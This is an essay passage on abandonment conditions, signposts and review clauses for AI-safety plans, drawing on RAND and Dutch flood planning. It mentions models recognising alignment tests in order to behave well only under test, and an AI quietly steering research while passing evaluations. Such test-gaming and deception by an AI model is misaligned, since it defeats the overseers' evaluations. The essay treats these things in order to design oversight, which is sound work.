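The second row is the strongest case for keeping plans general. If a model breaks into another company's systems, everyone at the laboratory will know something has gone wrong, whatever the plan predicted. Detail doesn't help them notice the failure and only makes them more reluctant to change course. The general plan is therefore better than even the plan with exits, unless detail has other benefits worth more than 2.0.

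The choice of plan hardly matters in the last two rows, because the expected loss is between 39 and 40 in every case. A laboratory that can't detect its failures needs better tests, and one that detects them but ignores them needs someone with the power to stop it.

### Signposts and triggers

Military planners and water engineers have spent decades trying to make failures visible early enough to act on. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed at the RAND research institute for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. The method is mainly for improving an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan, then ask which could plausibly fail within the planning period. Dewar's later book of the same title calls assumptions that meet both conditions "load-bearing,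 vulnerable assumptions".

For each assumption, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that the assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. They also plan shaping actions, meant to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, meant to prepare for its failure. In RAND's example of a picnic, nobody can stop the rain, but the hosts can hedge by clearing a space indoors.

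Dewar and colleagues warn that signposts are hard to choose well, because they should be unambiguous and difficult to fake. They were thinking of an enemy sending false messages, but AI developers face a similar problem. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can recognize an alignment test could behave well only during the test.

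Planners can't take every precaution at once, so they must also decide which ones can wait. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption might fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. If the warning would come early enough, planners can wait for it before responding. If not, they should consider acting now, unless the response would be quick enough to help after the assumption had failed.

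They illustrate this with the oil company Shell, which used signposts before RAND wrote its method down. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners noticed that prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved, because European countries might then drop their informal 35% limit on Soviet gas. They identified politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Meanwhile, Shell worked to cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

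This success story comes from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz and was picked after the outcome was known. Dewar and colleagues had to presume that Shell followed its planned responses once the signposts appeared, because the book gives no details. They also admit that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works without a competing plan to compare it with.

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method Dutch researchers developed largely for climate change, focuses more on timing. A plan is a sequence of possible actions, each of which works only up to some point. A dyke, for example, may be high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise but not for a metre. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, explain that planners should find the latest date for a decision by working backwards from that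 point, allowing time to study, prepare and build the next measure. Planners should set the trigger, a critical value of a signpost, so that the signal arrives before that date.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track the outside cause, such as sea level, from those that track results, such as flood damage. The cause usually gives an earlier and clearer signal, but damage is more likely to convince the people who have to act. In the notation above, sea level would improve *s* and flood damage would improve *a*, which is a reason to monitor both.

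The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences and water supply, uses this approach. By 2018 it had found signs that the sea might rise faster and further than its scenarios assumed. These led to more research, but the programme had not yet sped up or changed its measures. That may well have been right, since the signs were uncertain and the sea rises slowly enough to allow time for study. But an organization reluctant to change course would behave the same way. One of the three researchers who described the programme worked for the official in charge of it, so an independent account would be useful.

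The method has spread since then. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers in depth and concluded that the method was moving from theory into practice, though long-term planning and funding were still problems. Funding matters for an AI developer because a replacement plan that nobody has paid for will not be ready when the trigger is reached.

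### How quickly assumptions expire

AI developers may have far less time between a signal and the date when they must act than sea-level planners, who usually have years. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks.

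This pace may not last. A forum commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the backlog of research then arrived all at once. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI measured it on only a small amount of text.

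Even if the jump was a one-off, a plan written in 2025 that assumed pretraining would keep improving slowly would have been wrong within months. The cause of the jump matters more for the next plan, because a jump that came from a backlog would not happen again.

The faster pace also changes where a laboratory should put its triggers. Suppose a laboratory knows that its current safety methods will stop working at a certain level of loss, and that it needs nine months to prepare better ones. It should start preparing when loss is about 0.017 above that level at the old pace, but 0.117 above it at the new pace. A trigger that allowed enough time in 2025 would now leave the laboratory about five or six weeks.

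In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers base shared safety standards on loss. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is the kind of trigger the Dutch planners recommend, and it is harder to dispute than a judgement about how dangerous a model seems.

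However, Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. A trigger based only on loss would have missed that progress. Testing capabilities directly is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. So it may be best to use loss to decide when to run a safety test, and the test's result to decide whether the plan has failed.

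### An exit for AI-assisted alignment research

The plan to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment is a good example to work through. OpenAI's Superalignment team adopted it in 2023, and it rests on a fairly clear assumption that the AI's findings will be reliable even when people can't check all of them.

Here is a possible abandonment condition for that plan, with a review clause beside it. It uses the earlier example of 50 test models that a separate team has secretly trained to misbehave:

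| | Abandonment condition | Review clause |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Our AI systems can reliably find dangerous flaws in new models | The same |
| Observable sign | How many of the 50 planted flaws the AI finds, and how many of 50 normal models it wrongly flags | Those results, mistakes in AI-written research, and the amount of work nobody could check |
| Threshold | Fewer than 35 flaws found, more than 6 normal models flagged, or no valid test by the deadline | None |
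| Date | 30 June 2027, then each time pretraining loss has fallen by another 0.05 | Every six months, and within two weeks of any new kind of failure |
| Who judges | An outside evaluator who had no part in the plan | Five people, at least three from outside the project, who write down their views before they meet |
| What stops | Training of any more capable model | Nothing at once, but no larger training run may start until the panel has given a written decision |
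| What replaces it | Research led by people, using AI only for work they can check, with staff and computing power already set aside | Whatever the panel decides |

The laboratory expects its AI to find about 40 of the flaws, but the threshold is 35 to allow for bad luck. A system that finds 80% of such flaws on average would miss the threshold about 3% of the time, while one that finds 60% would miss it about 90% of the time. The limit on wrongly flagged models prevents a system from passing by flagging every model.

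A missing test counts as a failure because the laboratory could otherwise avoid the condition by never running the test. The test should also be invalid if the AI can tell which models are part of it, given what Girit, Hariharan and Shor found. The evaluator could mix the test models into the AI's ordinary work and check whether the AI can pick them out.

At the 2026 pace, loss would fall by 0.05 in about four months. If progress returned to its earlier pace, the same fall would take more than two years, so the laboratory would avoid unnecessary tests. But loss could stay flat while reinforcement learning made the model much more capable, so a careful laboratory would also repeat the test before any large increase in reinforcement learning.

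An outside evaluator must be able to publish the result. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors, but competitors would learn little about how to build a better model from a count of planted flaws.

The replacement is probably the hardest part to get right. Research that people can check may be too slow to make much more capable models safe, in which case the laboratory would have to stay at its current level for a long time. The laboratory should say so in the plan. If its leaders find that unacceptable, they are unlikely to honour the exit, and it is better to learn this in advance.

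### When to use each clause

An abandonment condition suits a failure that people can describe beforehand and measure without many false alarms. It also suits situations where there is little time to deliberate, or where the people in charge have a lot to lose by stopping. The condition in the table is a reasonable candidate because a sound approach would rarely trigger it. If the only available test failed sound approaches a third of the time, having an exit would lose most of its advantage.

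A review clause is better when the evidence is mixed or the danger is unforeseen. The AI might find all 50 planted flaws and still miss a natural flaw that looks nothing like them. It might also do excellent work on the test while quietly steering the rest of its research in a bad direction. A panel could notice odd patterns that a count of planted flaws would not show. OpenAI's pause in July 2026 likewise depended on judgement, because its tests had missed the problem.

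In the formula, a review clause mainly raises *s*, since it makes people look for problems they had not listed, and an abandonment condition mainly raises *a*. Because *s* and *a* are multiplied, a laboratory that is already strong on one will usually gain more from improving the other. For example, a team that has excellent tests but habitually explains away the results needs an abandonment condition, while better reviews are the priority if the team stops readily but knows little about its models.

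Many plans could use both an abandonment condition and a panel, as this one does. The condition would cover the central assumption, and the panel would look at everything else. The panel should not be able to waive the condition, though, or the condition would become another review clause.

### Keeping an alternative available

People who may need to abandon a plan also need an alternative to it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but argues that if it did, the project's leaders should "maintain optionality", which means staying able to give up on building AGI quickly if strong evidence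 showed that they couldn't do it safely.

Much of the proposal aims to make stopping easy. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated contact, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also have checkpoints before and after pretraining, before staff used a model, and before the model gained access to new systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to argue that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to agree. If the board couldn't agree, the project would stop, whereas most failing projects continue when nobody makes a decision.

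The proposal is vaguer about what evidence should end the race. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking problems such as deception and whether methods for reducing them keep working as models grow, but does not give thresholds. The proposal is more definite that developers should pause work on making models more capable if it becomes clear that researchers cannot develop reliable tests in time. This is sensible in the case where failures are almost always hidden, because no plan does much good there and waiting for a visible failure would mean waiting too long.

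A single national project would not be at risk of less careful American companies overtaking it, so it could set one standard for everyone. But it could also be harder to stop than a company. One utility and a few government bodies kept Shoreham going for years. A national AGI project would have the government's prestige, a large budget and probably a rivalry with China behind it.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to work on alternatives from the beginning. One team would develop technology to verify international limits on AI, and another would prepare for diplomacy with rival countries, including what to do if the risks proved unacceptable. In RAND's terms these are hedging actions. The money spent on them may be wasted, but without them the board's only alternative to continuing would be to let another country build AGI first, so the board would probably vote to continue.
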